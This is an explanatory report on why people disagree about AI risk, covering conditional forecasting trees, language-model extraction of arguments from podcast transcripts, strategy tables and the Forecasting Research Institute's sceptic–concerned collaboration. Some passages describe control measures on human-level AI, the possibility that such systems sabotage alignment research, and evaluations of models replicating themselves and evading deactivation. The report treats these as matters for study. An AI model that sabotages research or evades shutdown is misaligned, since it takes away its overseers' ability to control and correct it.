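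*All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a LessWrong post, raises a deeper problem with comparing people by asking them all how various events would change one forecast. People who disagree often see the world differently, so events that are central to one person's thinking may mean little to another. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* similarly lists emerging technologies among the subjects where experts disagree about basic causal mechanisms as well as probabilities. Interviews partly solve this problem because each expert can propose their own events, but much of an expert's reasoning about how those events fit together is lost once other people rate them as separate questions.

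The experts had answered different sets of questions, so the team drew a tree for the whole group by multiplying the group's average forecast, 17%, by the average proportional change for each question. Because of this averaging, the resulting tree may not match any one expert's beliefs.

Conditional trees have an advantage over argument diagrams because each forecaster has said in advance how a particular answer would change their forecast. The first answers are due in 2030. If a forecaster expected to become much more worried after a certain event and then doesn't, the event was probably less important to their thinking than they had believed. *Conditional Trees* (2024), from the forecasting site Metaculus, opened four of the most informative questions and the question about extinction to the public, so many more than eight people can now make such predictions.

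### Reasoning chains from transcripts

Researchers don't have to interview anyone if AI models can find the reasoning in what people have already said. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presented a system that extracts probabilistic models from text. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, who work at business schools, does not use probabilities. Its September 2026 version analysed the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews in which many guests have talked about AI, and covered almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

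Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their work with the source and made the final decision. The method has five steps:

1. **Summarise.** The models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. **Extract the reasoning.** They identify the guest's conclusions and the chain of premises that leads to each one, and give every premise a type.
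3. **Find disagreements.** Within a topic, they pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. A pair counts as a disagreement only if the same person could not hold both conclusions.
4. **Locate the divergences.** A divergence is a point at which the two chains make incompatible claims about the same thing.
5. **Separate roots from derivatives.** A derivative divergence would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A root divergence does not depend on any other.

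There are five types of premise:

| Type | Basic form | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | X is or was the case | Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine (Roman Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | X will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (Yann LeCun) |
| Causal | X leads to Y | Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones (LeCun) |
| Definitional | X counts as Y | Permanent control of superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) |
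| Evaluative | X is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable (Andrew Huberman) |

People rarely spell out a whole argument in conversation. The models therefore supply the premises an argument needs, on the assumption that the speaker means to be coherent. Yampolskiy, for instance, compared keeping AI safe forever to writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the unspoken premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk needed at least one such addition. Guests stated more than 90% of their factual premises and forecasts aloud, but left 42.5% of their evaluative premises and 39.7% of their definitions implicit.

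### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy are both computer scientists, and they appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that developers can manage them step by step. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. The models found seven divergences between them, of which three were roots:

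- whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (forecast)
- whether a large number of good AI systems could make the failures of rogue ones recoverable (causal)
- whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to risks that allow no second chance (factual)

The other four came from the disagreement about gradual development. They included whether developers can guarantee that an AI will obey its guardrails, and whether AI is more like a turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades, or a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues point out that the two men do not disagree about values, since both consider human extinction unacceptable.

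This is much clearer than listening to the two episodes, but the roots are less reliable than they look. For the forecast, the models set LeCun's premise that superintelligence will emerge gradually against Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves and encounter malevolent people. Someone could believe both. They do disagree about whether safety measures can keep up, but that dispute seems to be as much about what happens after gradual progress as about whether progress will be gradual. Since four other divergences depend on this root, an error in it would distort most of the map.

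The other two roots may be the same. In both, the models paired LeCun's position with the same premise from Yampolskiy, that an existential risk gives no second chance. If the two men agreed that good AI systems could make such failures recoverable, they would have little reason to keep arguing about whether the history of countermeasures applies.

### What divided the optimists from the pessimists

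On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared 9,182 pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion, excluding pairs by the same speaker, and classified 82% as contradictory. Nearly all the contradictory pairs had at least one divergence. There were 19,499 divergences in total, including 12,761 roots.

Koçak and colleagues compare each premise type's share of the roots with its share of the premises in the same pairs. Raw shares would be misleading because guests use some types far more than others. If 40% of the premises were factual and disagreements were spread randomly across them, about 40% of the roots would be factual too.

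| Type | Share of roots | Baseline | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |

Definitions make up the remaining 4% or so. Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the roots, so the guests mostly disagreed about how AI works and what it will do. Almost one root in five is factual, more than the share for values, so disputes about facts are rare only relative to the number of facts the guests cite.

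The method can find disagreements about values when speakers express them. The same models compared opinions about AI companions, including those of Eugenia Kuyda, who defended the companions as a remedy for loneliness, and Huberman, a sceptic. Huberman did not dispute the benefits Kuyda had measured, and the models traced all of their disagreements to values. Across the whole debate about AI companions, disagreements about values made up 33.4% of the total, compared with a baseline of 25.6%, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

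The percentages are less exact than they look because some of the models' labels are questionable. The investor Marc Andreessen's argument includes the premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models classed this as evaluative, although it is a standard of evidence and not a moral value. They classed Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance as factual, although it is partly about the future. Koçak and colleagues accept that their five types do not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good grounds for belief. Better labels might even strengthen their main result, since some "factual" roots would become forecasts and some "evaluative" ones would no longer concern values.

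A remark from 2018 can be paired with one from 2026, so some of the differences between forecasts may reflect what people knew at the time. A guest with several conclusions also appears in more pairs than a guest with one. The researchers widened their intervals to allow for conclusions that appear in many pairs, but wider intervals don't make the podcast's guests representative of people who write AI policy.

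### Checking the models' work

Two doctoral students checked part of the output. After training, each independently extracted the reasoning from 30 of the summaries, then reviewed what the models had produced from the same text. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and both reported that the models had missed arguments the students had extracted. In June 2026, after the researchers improved the method, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented.

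That is good evidence that the models can extract an argument from a summary. But the second check reused the first check's 30 summaries, so it is weaker evidence of how the models handle new ones. The students also worked from summaries written by other models, and they did not check the later steps, in which the models determine whether two people disagree, where they diverge and which divergences are roots. The percentages for existential risk depend on all of those steps. The researchers do report how often the models gave the same answers, but models can make the same mistake.

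Koçak and colleagues may also have missed values that the guests left unspoken. They respond to this worry by pointing to the 42.5% of evaluative premises that the models recovered, and they note that Rosenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI risk after months of discussion between opponents. However, the models add a premise only when the stated argument needs it. If a guest distrusts regulation and therefore looks for technical reasons to think AI is safe, those reasons may form a complete argument that never mentions regulation. The guests' conclusions were also about how dangerous AI is, so their agreement that extinction would be bad is weak evidence that they share the values that bear on policy.

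Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning that led to an opinion. This difference matters for a crux map. To test whether a divergence is a root, the models check whether settling it would remove other divergences, not whether it would change the speaker's conclusion, and nobody asked the speakers whether it would. LeCun might lose the argument about gradual progress and still think the risks manageable for a reason he never mentioned on the podcast.

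## Tables that match strategies to scenarios, tested on published plans

The podcast guests' chains of reasoning ended in conclusions about how dangerous AI is, which leaves open what governments should do about it. A conditional strategy table addresses that question with a grid whose axes are uncertain facts and whose cells name the best strategy if those facts hold. If such a table explained why people disagree, we could use someone's beliefs about AI to find the right cell and guess which plan they had published.

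### Alignment difficulty and timelines

In December 2024, Martin, Bullock and Katzke compared three of the prescriptions described earlier: cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium. One axis of their table is the time left until transformative AI, which they define as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. They classify less than five years as short, five to 20 years as medium, and more than 20 years as long.

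The other axis is how hard alignment will turn out to be, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, developers can succeed with methods they already use, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Levels 4 to 7 call for methods that are still experimental, such as probes that examine what goes on inside a model. At levels 8 to 10, either developers need a fundamentally new approach or nothing they try will work.

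Martin and colleagues drew the result as a heat map. Reduced to nine cells, it looks roughly like this:

| Alignment | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is only two or three years away | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
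| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

Cooperative development is the best strategy when there is time for regulators to learn and for careful developers to build defences before dangerous AI spreads. It also keeps other options open, because a country that starts with shared rules can tighten them into a moratorium or switch to a race, whereas a race is hard to leave once rivals have joined it. If more than 20 years remain, cooperative development is the best strategy even if alignment is very hard, since researchers may find a safer kind of AI in that time.

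Strategic advantage suits a world where AI is close and alignment is manageable. In that world, each country has a strong incentive to break any agreement, and dangerous systems may reach criminals before anyone is ready for them. A single government project can restrict access and put as much effort into alignment as it likes, without waiting for regulators to agree on standards.

If alignment is hard, Martin and colleagues call the race to build AI a "suicide race", because it doesn't matter who gets there first. In that case, they favour a moratorium unless AI is decades away. They also see more reason for a moratorium if alignment is easy but AI is only two or three years away, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse, upheaval and conflict between states.

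### What the table holds constant

Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle. They rank cooperative development as the most feasible and a moratorium as the least, but the ranking doesn't affect the cells. They also assume that good-faith talks with China are possible, that strong evidence of danger could persuade states to slow down together, and that regulators could make companies test their models for alignment. People often reject a moratorium because they doubt one of these things. There is no separate cell, for example, for someone who is sure that alignment is hard but thinks China would cheat on any treaty.

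Martin and colleagues also assume that the person using the table starts roughly indifferent between the three strategies. They call this assumption unrealistic, and say they made it to separate the effects of timelines and alignment difficulty from everything else. Their example is a person who strongly dislikes strategic advantage because she expects it to cause a global conflict. She should dislike it less if alignment is easy and AI is near, but she may still dislike it.

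Suppose she starts with a 30-point preference for cooperative development over strategic advantage, and a short timeline moves her ten points toward strategic advantage. She has moved in the direction the table shows, but she still recommends cooperative development, which leads by 20 points. The cells give the size and direction of the shift, so to predict her plan we would also need to know her starting preference.

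Much of what people value enters through that starting point. Martin and colleagues also rank outcomes the same way for everyone: first avoid extinction and futures full of suffering, then avoid locking in bad values, then leave room for moral progress. They consider this order compatible with many moral and political views. But readers can't use such a table to trace a disagreement to values, because its makers removed differences in values before filling in the cells.

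### Tables with other axes

In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company divides the future along a single axis, the difficulty of making advanced AI safe.

| Scenario | What is true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing safety methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with other effects of AI |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find safe ways to train powerful models and spread them |
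| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and sound the alarm |

In another, "near-pessimistic" scenario, the world might halt AI progress while researchers work on safety. Anthropic runs what it calls a portfolio of research, with projects that would be useful in different scenarios, and prioritizes finding out which scenario is real. It warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so it says it should always assume the world may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence to the contrary.

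A portfolio is a sensible response to uncertainty for a company that can assign its researchers to many projects. It helps a government less, because a government can't halt AI development and race ahead in the same year. Anthropic's portfolio also includes one large commitment that it can't easily spread across scenarios. It argues that serious safety research needs the most advanced models, so it builds them while it waits for evidence about which scenario is true.

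Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, used a different layout. They work on governance at MIRI. The rows of their table are four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and the columns are four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
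| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop AI development, and a Halt is the decision to use it. In the US National Project, the American government races to control AI worldwide. Light-Touch is close to the present situation. Under Threat of Sabotage, states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to damage them. "Bad lock-in" means a harmful and permanent state of affairs, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

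The Off Switch row is at least as good as every other row in every column, so it would rank first however much weight a reader gave to war compared with misuse, or to dictatorship compared with extinction. If greater optimism about alignment led us to lower the US National Project's risk of losing control from high to low, the project would match the Off Switch on loss of control and misuse but still do worse on war and lock-in. According to these ratings, alignment difficulty isn't a crux in the choice between those two.

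People must therefore disagree for reasons outside the ratings. Barnett and Scher say that a Halt is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy. In their treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues add that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. An opponent of the treaty could accept all 16 ratings and still reject the plan because of these drawbacks, or because she thinks no government will sign. She could also reject the ratings, which are Barnett and Scher's own judgements.

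Political will could also be an axis, though unlike the others it concerns governments rather than AI. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, recommends Plan A, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Its Plan S is a much longer global pause. In an online discussion of the report, one reader wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other. One of the plan's authors replied that such rules would damage public understanding of the risks, but that he was open to them if the political will appeared and somebody found a way to limit the harm. His advice could therefore become much stricter without any change in his forecast for AI.

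### Axes that bring other beliefs with them

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are correlated with other factors, even though a grid encourages readers to change one belief at a time. Longer timelines usually mean a slower takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating little of the economy to all of it. Hard alignment and short timelines both tend to favour attackers over defenders, because defenders have fewer AI systems they can trust and less time to install protections throughout society.

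A column labelled "short timeline" therefore combines the beliefs that AI will arrive soon, change the economy fast and help attackers most. Someone who holds only some of these beliefs might expect human-level AI in three years but expect hospitals, banks and ministries to take 30 years to adopt it. The table would group her with people who fear sudden upheaval, although she has less reason than they do to want emergency measures.

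If both axes are correlated with an advantage for attackers, they may well be correlated with each other. Multiplying their probabilities would then give the wrong answer, as it does when an argument map is missing an arrow between two boxes. If short timelines and hard alignment are each 50% likely, the cell where both are true has a probability of 25% if they are independent, but 40% if alignment is hard in 80% of the worlds where AI arrives soon. That is one of the cells where a moratorium wins, so a reader who treated the axes as independent would underestimate the case for it.

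### The best plan for a cell and the best plan under uncertainty

Each cell gives the best strategy for somebody who knows that the world is in that cell. Nobody knows which cell the world is in, and the best action under uncertainty may differ from the best action in the most likely cell.

Choosing the best strategy for the most likely scenario can be a mistake, as the scores used earlier to define a crux show. Building scores 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard, while pausing scores 80 if it is easy and 40 if it is hard. If there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard, the more likely scenario favors building. But building has an expected score of 60 and pausing has 64, so an adviser who planned only for the most likely scenario would choose the worse action. She would make the same mistake at any probability of hard alignment between 1/3 and 1/2, and near 1/2 she would lose almost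 ten points of expected score.

A table that lists only the winner in each scenario can also leave out the best plan. Regulated development, the option added at the end of the earlier example, scores 92 if alignment is easy and 25 if it is hard. Building scores higher in the easy case and pausing scores higher in the hard one, so the table would omit regulated development. But at a 40% chance that alignment is hard, it scores 65.2, more than building or pausing. Compromise plans are often omitted this way because they do tolerably well in several futures but are not the best choice in any one of them.

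A reader of Martin and colleagues' table made the same objection. He argued that cooperative development is the right choice only if alignment is easy "with extremely high probability". He thought even a modest chance that alignment is hard would favour a moratorium, because a misaligned superintelligence would do far more damage than an unnecessary delay. He made one exception for people who think a moratorium might permanently prevent anyone from building a safe AI. He also said supporters of strategic advantage should be confident that they would win the race and that the world would be better off if they did.

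One of the table's makers agreed with much of this. He said the cells assume certainty about timelines and alignment, and that a calculation with full probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more often than the table does. But he pointed out that a moratorium can fail. The most careful developers might stop, lose their lead and leave a careless one to build the first dangerous system before any defences are ready. He thought a half-successful moratorium would be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible.

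His reply can reverse the result. Say that a failed pause is worth 50 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard. At a 40% chance that alignment is hard, a successful pause still scores 64, but a failed one scores 30. If *q* is the probability that the pause succeeds, an attempt to pause is worth

64q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 34q,

which is more than the 60 points for building only if *q* is above 88%. Two advisers could agree about timelines and alignment, and even about the score for every outcome, then give opposite advice because one thinks a treaty has a 95% chance of holding and the other thinks it has an 80% chance. Martin and colleagues assumed that every strategy is feasible so that they could fill in their cells, and in doing so they set aside a belief that can decide the matter.

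Every plan has assumptions that can fail in this way. According to *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, Google's April 2025 safety plan works only if eight conditions all hold. If eight independent conditions each had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 43% chance that all of them held. The post recommends plans with alternatives, which can work if any one of several conditions holds.

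Readers can also start with a policy and check how it does in each scenario. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five futures, from a new AI winter to an explosion in machine intelligence, and recommends that policymakers look for resilient policies by testing them against all five. This suits people who have to act before they know which future they are in. It is less useful for tracing a disagreement, since two people who want a resilient policy may still differ about which futures deserve the most weight.

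### Six published plans

Some published plans state beliefs that we can look up in Martin and colleagues' table. If those beliefs explain a plan, the strategy the table lists for them should match the one the plan recommends.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came out in June 2024. Kannegieter (2024), who criticised its assumptions, reports that it expects AGI as soon as 2027, and *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of course slides, quotes it as calling that date "strikingly plausible". That is a short timeline, though calling a date plausible is a weaker claim than giving it as a median forecast. On the essay's website, Aschenbrenner writes that controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and that it could easily go wrong during rapid progress. His beliefs belong in the cell for short timelines and moderate difficulty, where the table allows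 either a moratorium or the strategy he recommends, strategic advantage.

MIRI's plan is the example of a moratorium here. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 report, proposes a similar one lasting 20 years. MIRI's Barnett and Scher think that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, and that learning enough to build it safely could take decades of dedicated research. Their timeline could count as short or medium, but the table pairs hard alignment with a moratorium in both cases, which matches their recommendation.

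In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments take decisive action. Plan A uses about ten years of work by human-level AI to solve alignment, which suggests moderate to hard difficulty. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the AI Futures Project as recommending a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries keep developing AI slowly.

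Plan A matches its cell only if we read "moratorium" broadly. Martin and colleagues use the term for slowing AI down as well as stopping it, and Plan A holds systems at the level of top human experts for years. But Plan A also lets existing companies train better models under a limit that both governments gradually raise, which looks like cooperative development. The table excludes that strategy when AI is very near, because the incentives to break an agreement would be too strong.

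Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline of at least 50 years always leads to cooperative development in the table. Both that strategy and their resilience programme include defences against misuse. But cooperative development also gives trustworthy developers an advantage, which doesn't fit their rejection of nonproliferation, so their plan counts as a miss by the definitions used here.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a kind of deterrence that Barnett and Scher compare to their Threat of Sabotage scenario. Deterrence is not one of the table's three strategies, so no combination of beliefs could produce a match.

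Vitalik Buterin's 2023 plan, defensive acceleration, is to invest heavily in protective technologies so that they stay ahead of technologies attackers can use. Whether it matches depends on who classifies it. Martin and colleagues use it as an example of cooperative development, while Barnett and Scher discuss it under Light-Touch and are pessimistic about it because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. That belief about attack and defence is the obvious candidate for a crux, but Martin and colleagues' table has no separate axis for it.

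| Plan | Strategy in the matching cell | What the plan recommends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Strategic advantage | Loose hit |
| MIRI's Off Switch and Halt | Moratorium | Moratorium | Hit |
| *AI 2040* | Moratorium, or possibly strategic advantage | Verified slowdown | Loose hit |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Cooperative development | Resilience without nonproliferation | Miss |
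| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None fits | Deterrence by sabotage | Not covered |
| Defensive acceleration | Depends on an axis the table lacks | Defensive technology first | Not scored |

On a generous count, three of the four plans match, though a strict reader might count only one. Three matches is weaker evidence than it appears, because two of the cells accept either of two strategies. If each plan had picked one of the three strategies at random, at least three would have matched about 30% of the time.

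The sample isn't independent of the table either. Martin and colleagues took their strategies from a review of existing proposals, in which they named Aschenbrenner as an advocate of strategic advantage and MIRI as a supporter of a moratorium, so the table ought to fit the views it was partly made from. Someone else might also have sorted the plans differently. Barnett and Scher based their US National Project partly on writing by Dario Amodei, whose company Martin and colleagues describe as a supporter of cooperative development. With only six plans, reclassifying one would change the score noticeably. A sample this small can show that the table's categories are incomplete, but not how often beliefs about timelines and alignment lead to particular advice.

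### Similar beliefs, different advice

Comparing pairs of plans can be more informative than the count. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both expected transformative AI within about four years of writing, and both consider alignment unsolved but solvable. Yet Aschenbrenner's plan is for the free world to stay ahead of China, while the AI Futures Project's is for the United States to make a deal with China.

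Part of the difference is whether a deal could survive. Aschenbrenner thinks the pressure to race is too strong to escape, and *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* presents superintelligence as a decisive military advantage on which "the free world's very survival" depends. Scott Alexander, who helped to write Plan A but speaks for himself in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes how the deal would work if each side expected the other to cheat:

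1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies can design or make them, and all of those companies are in the United States, China or places under their strong influence.
2. They trace the existing chips through customer records and the power consumption of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing.

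Alexander adds that China might welcome such an agreement because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The plans differ over whether two rivals can verify a bargain, which is a separate question from when AI will arrive or how hard it is to align. Martin and colleagues treat the verification question as settled in their table.

Plan A and a longer pause are another close pair. One of Plan A's authors wrote in the AI Futures Project discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A reader who preferred the longer pause guessed that he considered alignment much harder than the author did. That would fit the table, in which harder alignment favours stricter measures. Similarly, another reader, who put the chance of extinction or lost control at 98% if research continued as usual, wanted a complete ban.

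But *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons against a longer delay that don't depend on how hard alignment is. Treaties break down. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before they lapsed, but the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted just over two years. A country that hid the missing 1.5% of its chips might use them to gain a decisive lead after more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would also improve until a small laboratory could train a dangerous system, and inspectors couldn't find every such laboratory. The longer the world waits, the longer it lives with other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

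Plan A also relies on the belief that human-level AI systems can be controlled while they do alignment research. They would work inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades and with other AI systems watching for suspicious behaviour. If these controls worked, the research might achieve in ten years what MIRI expects to take much longer. If they failed, the systems might sabotage the research. Two people could agree on how hard alignment is and still disagree about whether to trust these controls.

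### What happened when forecasts moved

Following one person over time would be a better test than comparing different people, since many of that person's other beliefs and values would stay roughly the same. The *AI 2027* team looks like a good case. According to Timewell, the team moved its date for the full automation of AI research from 2027 in the first scenario to 2030 in *AI 2040*.

The change is smaller than it appears. 2027 was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began the first scenario, and 2030 was his co-author Thomas Larsen's when they began the next one. Using different people's dates let the team spread its scenarios across its uncertainty. In late July 2026, Kokotajlo still said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that superintelligence was probably only a few years away. *AI 2027* was also a prediction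 rather than a recommendation like *AI 2040*, so there is no earlier Plan A to compare with the present one. Both dates were less than five years away at publication, so Martin and colleagues' table gives no reason to expect different advice.

A Lawfare episode reports that Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, but it still presents the plan as his policy recommendation.

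Hendrycks changed his advice from deterrence, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, to an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, which would put him in a different part of any table. He gave a political reason for the change and did not cite a new date for superintelligence or a new estimate of how hard it would be to align.

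## Structured collaborations between people who disagree

Anyone mapping cruxes from published plans has to guess which beliefs would change their authors' minds. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study under rules agreed in advance, so they can look for those beliefs themselves. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, according to the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Often a neutral umpire makes each side describe the other's view fairly, and both sides then agree which results would change their minds. In political psychology, one such collaboration tested three rival hypotheses about ideology and rigid beliefs in two studies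 with 6,181 participants (Bowes 2025, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*).

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and a co-author of the paper by Mellers and colleagues, helped bring the method to AI. In 2022, he and others at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters explained their forecasts of threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The two groups discussed these threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the participants hadn't had time to absorb the case for AI risk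 because they also had to cover a dozen other questions. The institute therefore ran a smaller study on AI alone.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues ran this study in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024, with a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom the institute expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To recruit this group, the institute started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. This was a sensible way to find capable advocates, but it meant that the two groups differed in profession, and probably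 in social circle, as well as in opinion.

The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI and related material. For eight weeks, both groups argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of the best, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

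Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 changed very little:

| | Median at the start (range) | Median at the end (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% (0.0000001% to 3%) | 0.12% (0.0001% to 2%) |
| Concerned | 25% (4% to 65%) | 20% (2.4% to 55%) |

By the end, the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group almost agreed, but typical members of the two groups were still about 20 points apart.

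Even the drop from 25% to 20% probably had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to respond. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason.

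Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| The groups had not engaged with or understood each other | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things by 2030 | Explains little of the gap |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for |
| They had different worldviews, beyond AI | Often connected to the dispute, but not studied in detail |

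They rejected the first explanation partly because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Thirteen of the 22 participants also said they were satisfied with the other group, while four were dissatisfied. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks.

### What the answers in 2030 could settle

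The two groups disagreed about many of the events that could happen by 2030. For example, the median concerned participant put the chance that the United States would require tests of AI systems before deployment at 80%, and the median sceptic put it at 10%. But the median person in either group wouldn't have changed their forecast of catastrophe after learning the answer. The same was true of whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles on its own.

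The two groups also found different questions informative. For the concerned participants, four of the five most informative questions were about alignment, such as whether experts would agree on a solution that should work in principle, and the fifth was about war between major powers. The sceptics were more interested in lethal technology and in AI caught seeking power. Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would be much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but this wouldn't move the median sceptic at all. One sceptic, under the alias Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them later.

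Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple conformity. They think participants more likely assumed that if people they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, something important must have happened. But the effect still limits what a map can achieve, because an event that alarms one group's experts may not alarm the other group until its own experts agree.

The question that did most to bring the groups together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, this was the best question for 49, while the runner-up was best for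 seven.

The pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use to represent the typical result had the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Evidence of the abilities would push Yael and Blake further apart, because it would increase Yael's worry much more than Blake's. They would move closer only if nobody had found the abilities by 2030, because Yael would then be somewhat less worried.

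On average, the question would reduce their disagreement by about 5%, but that figure depends on whose expectations we use. Yael thought a yes was 31.5% likely and Blake thought it was 15% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single probability of about 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds. With that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, or one point less than before. (They report 21.48, apparently because they applied the percentage from their logarithmic measure to the gap in points.)

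With Yael's own probability, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect her own forecast to fall on average and Blake's forecast barely moves. With Blake's probability, the gap narrows by about 1.8 points, so Blake, unlike Yael, expects the evidence to bring her a little closer. The pair's best crux is mostly a disagreement about what evaluators will find.

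The same effect explains why the question about alignment researchers would increase disagreement, by about 10% for the typical pair, Riley and Claire. Riley's forecast would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire's would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Claire gave only a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds, compared with Riley's 20%, so the combined probability is mostly on the outcome in which Riley becomes more worried.

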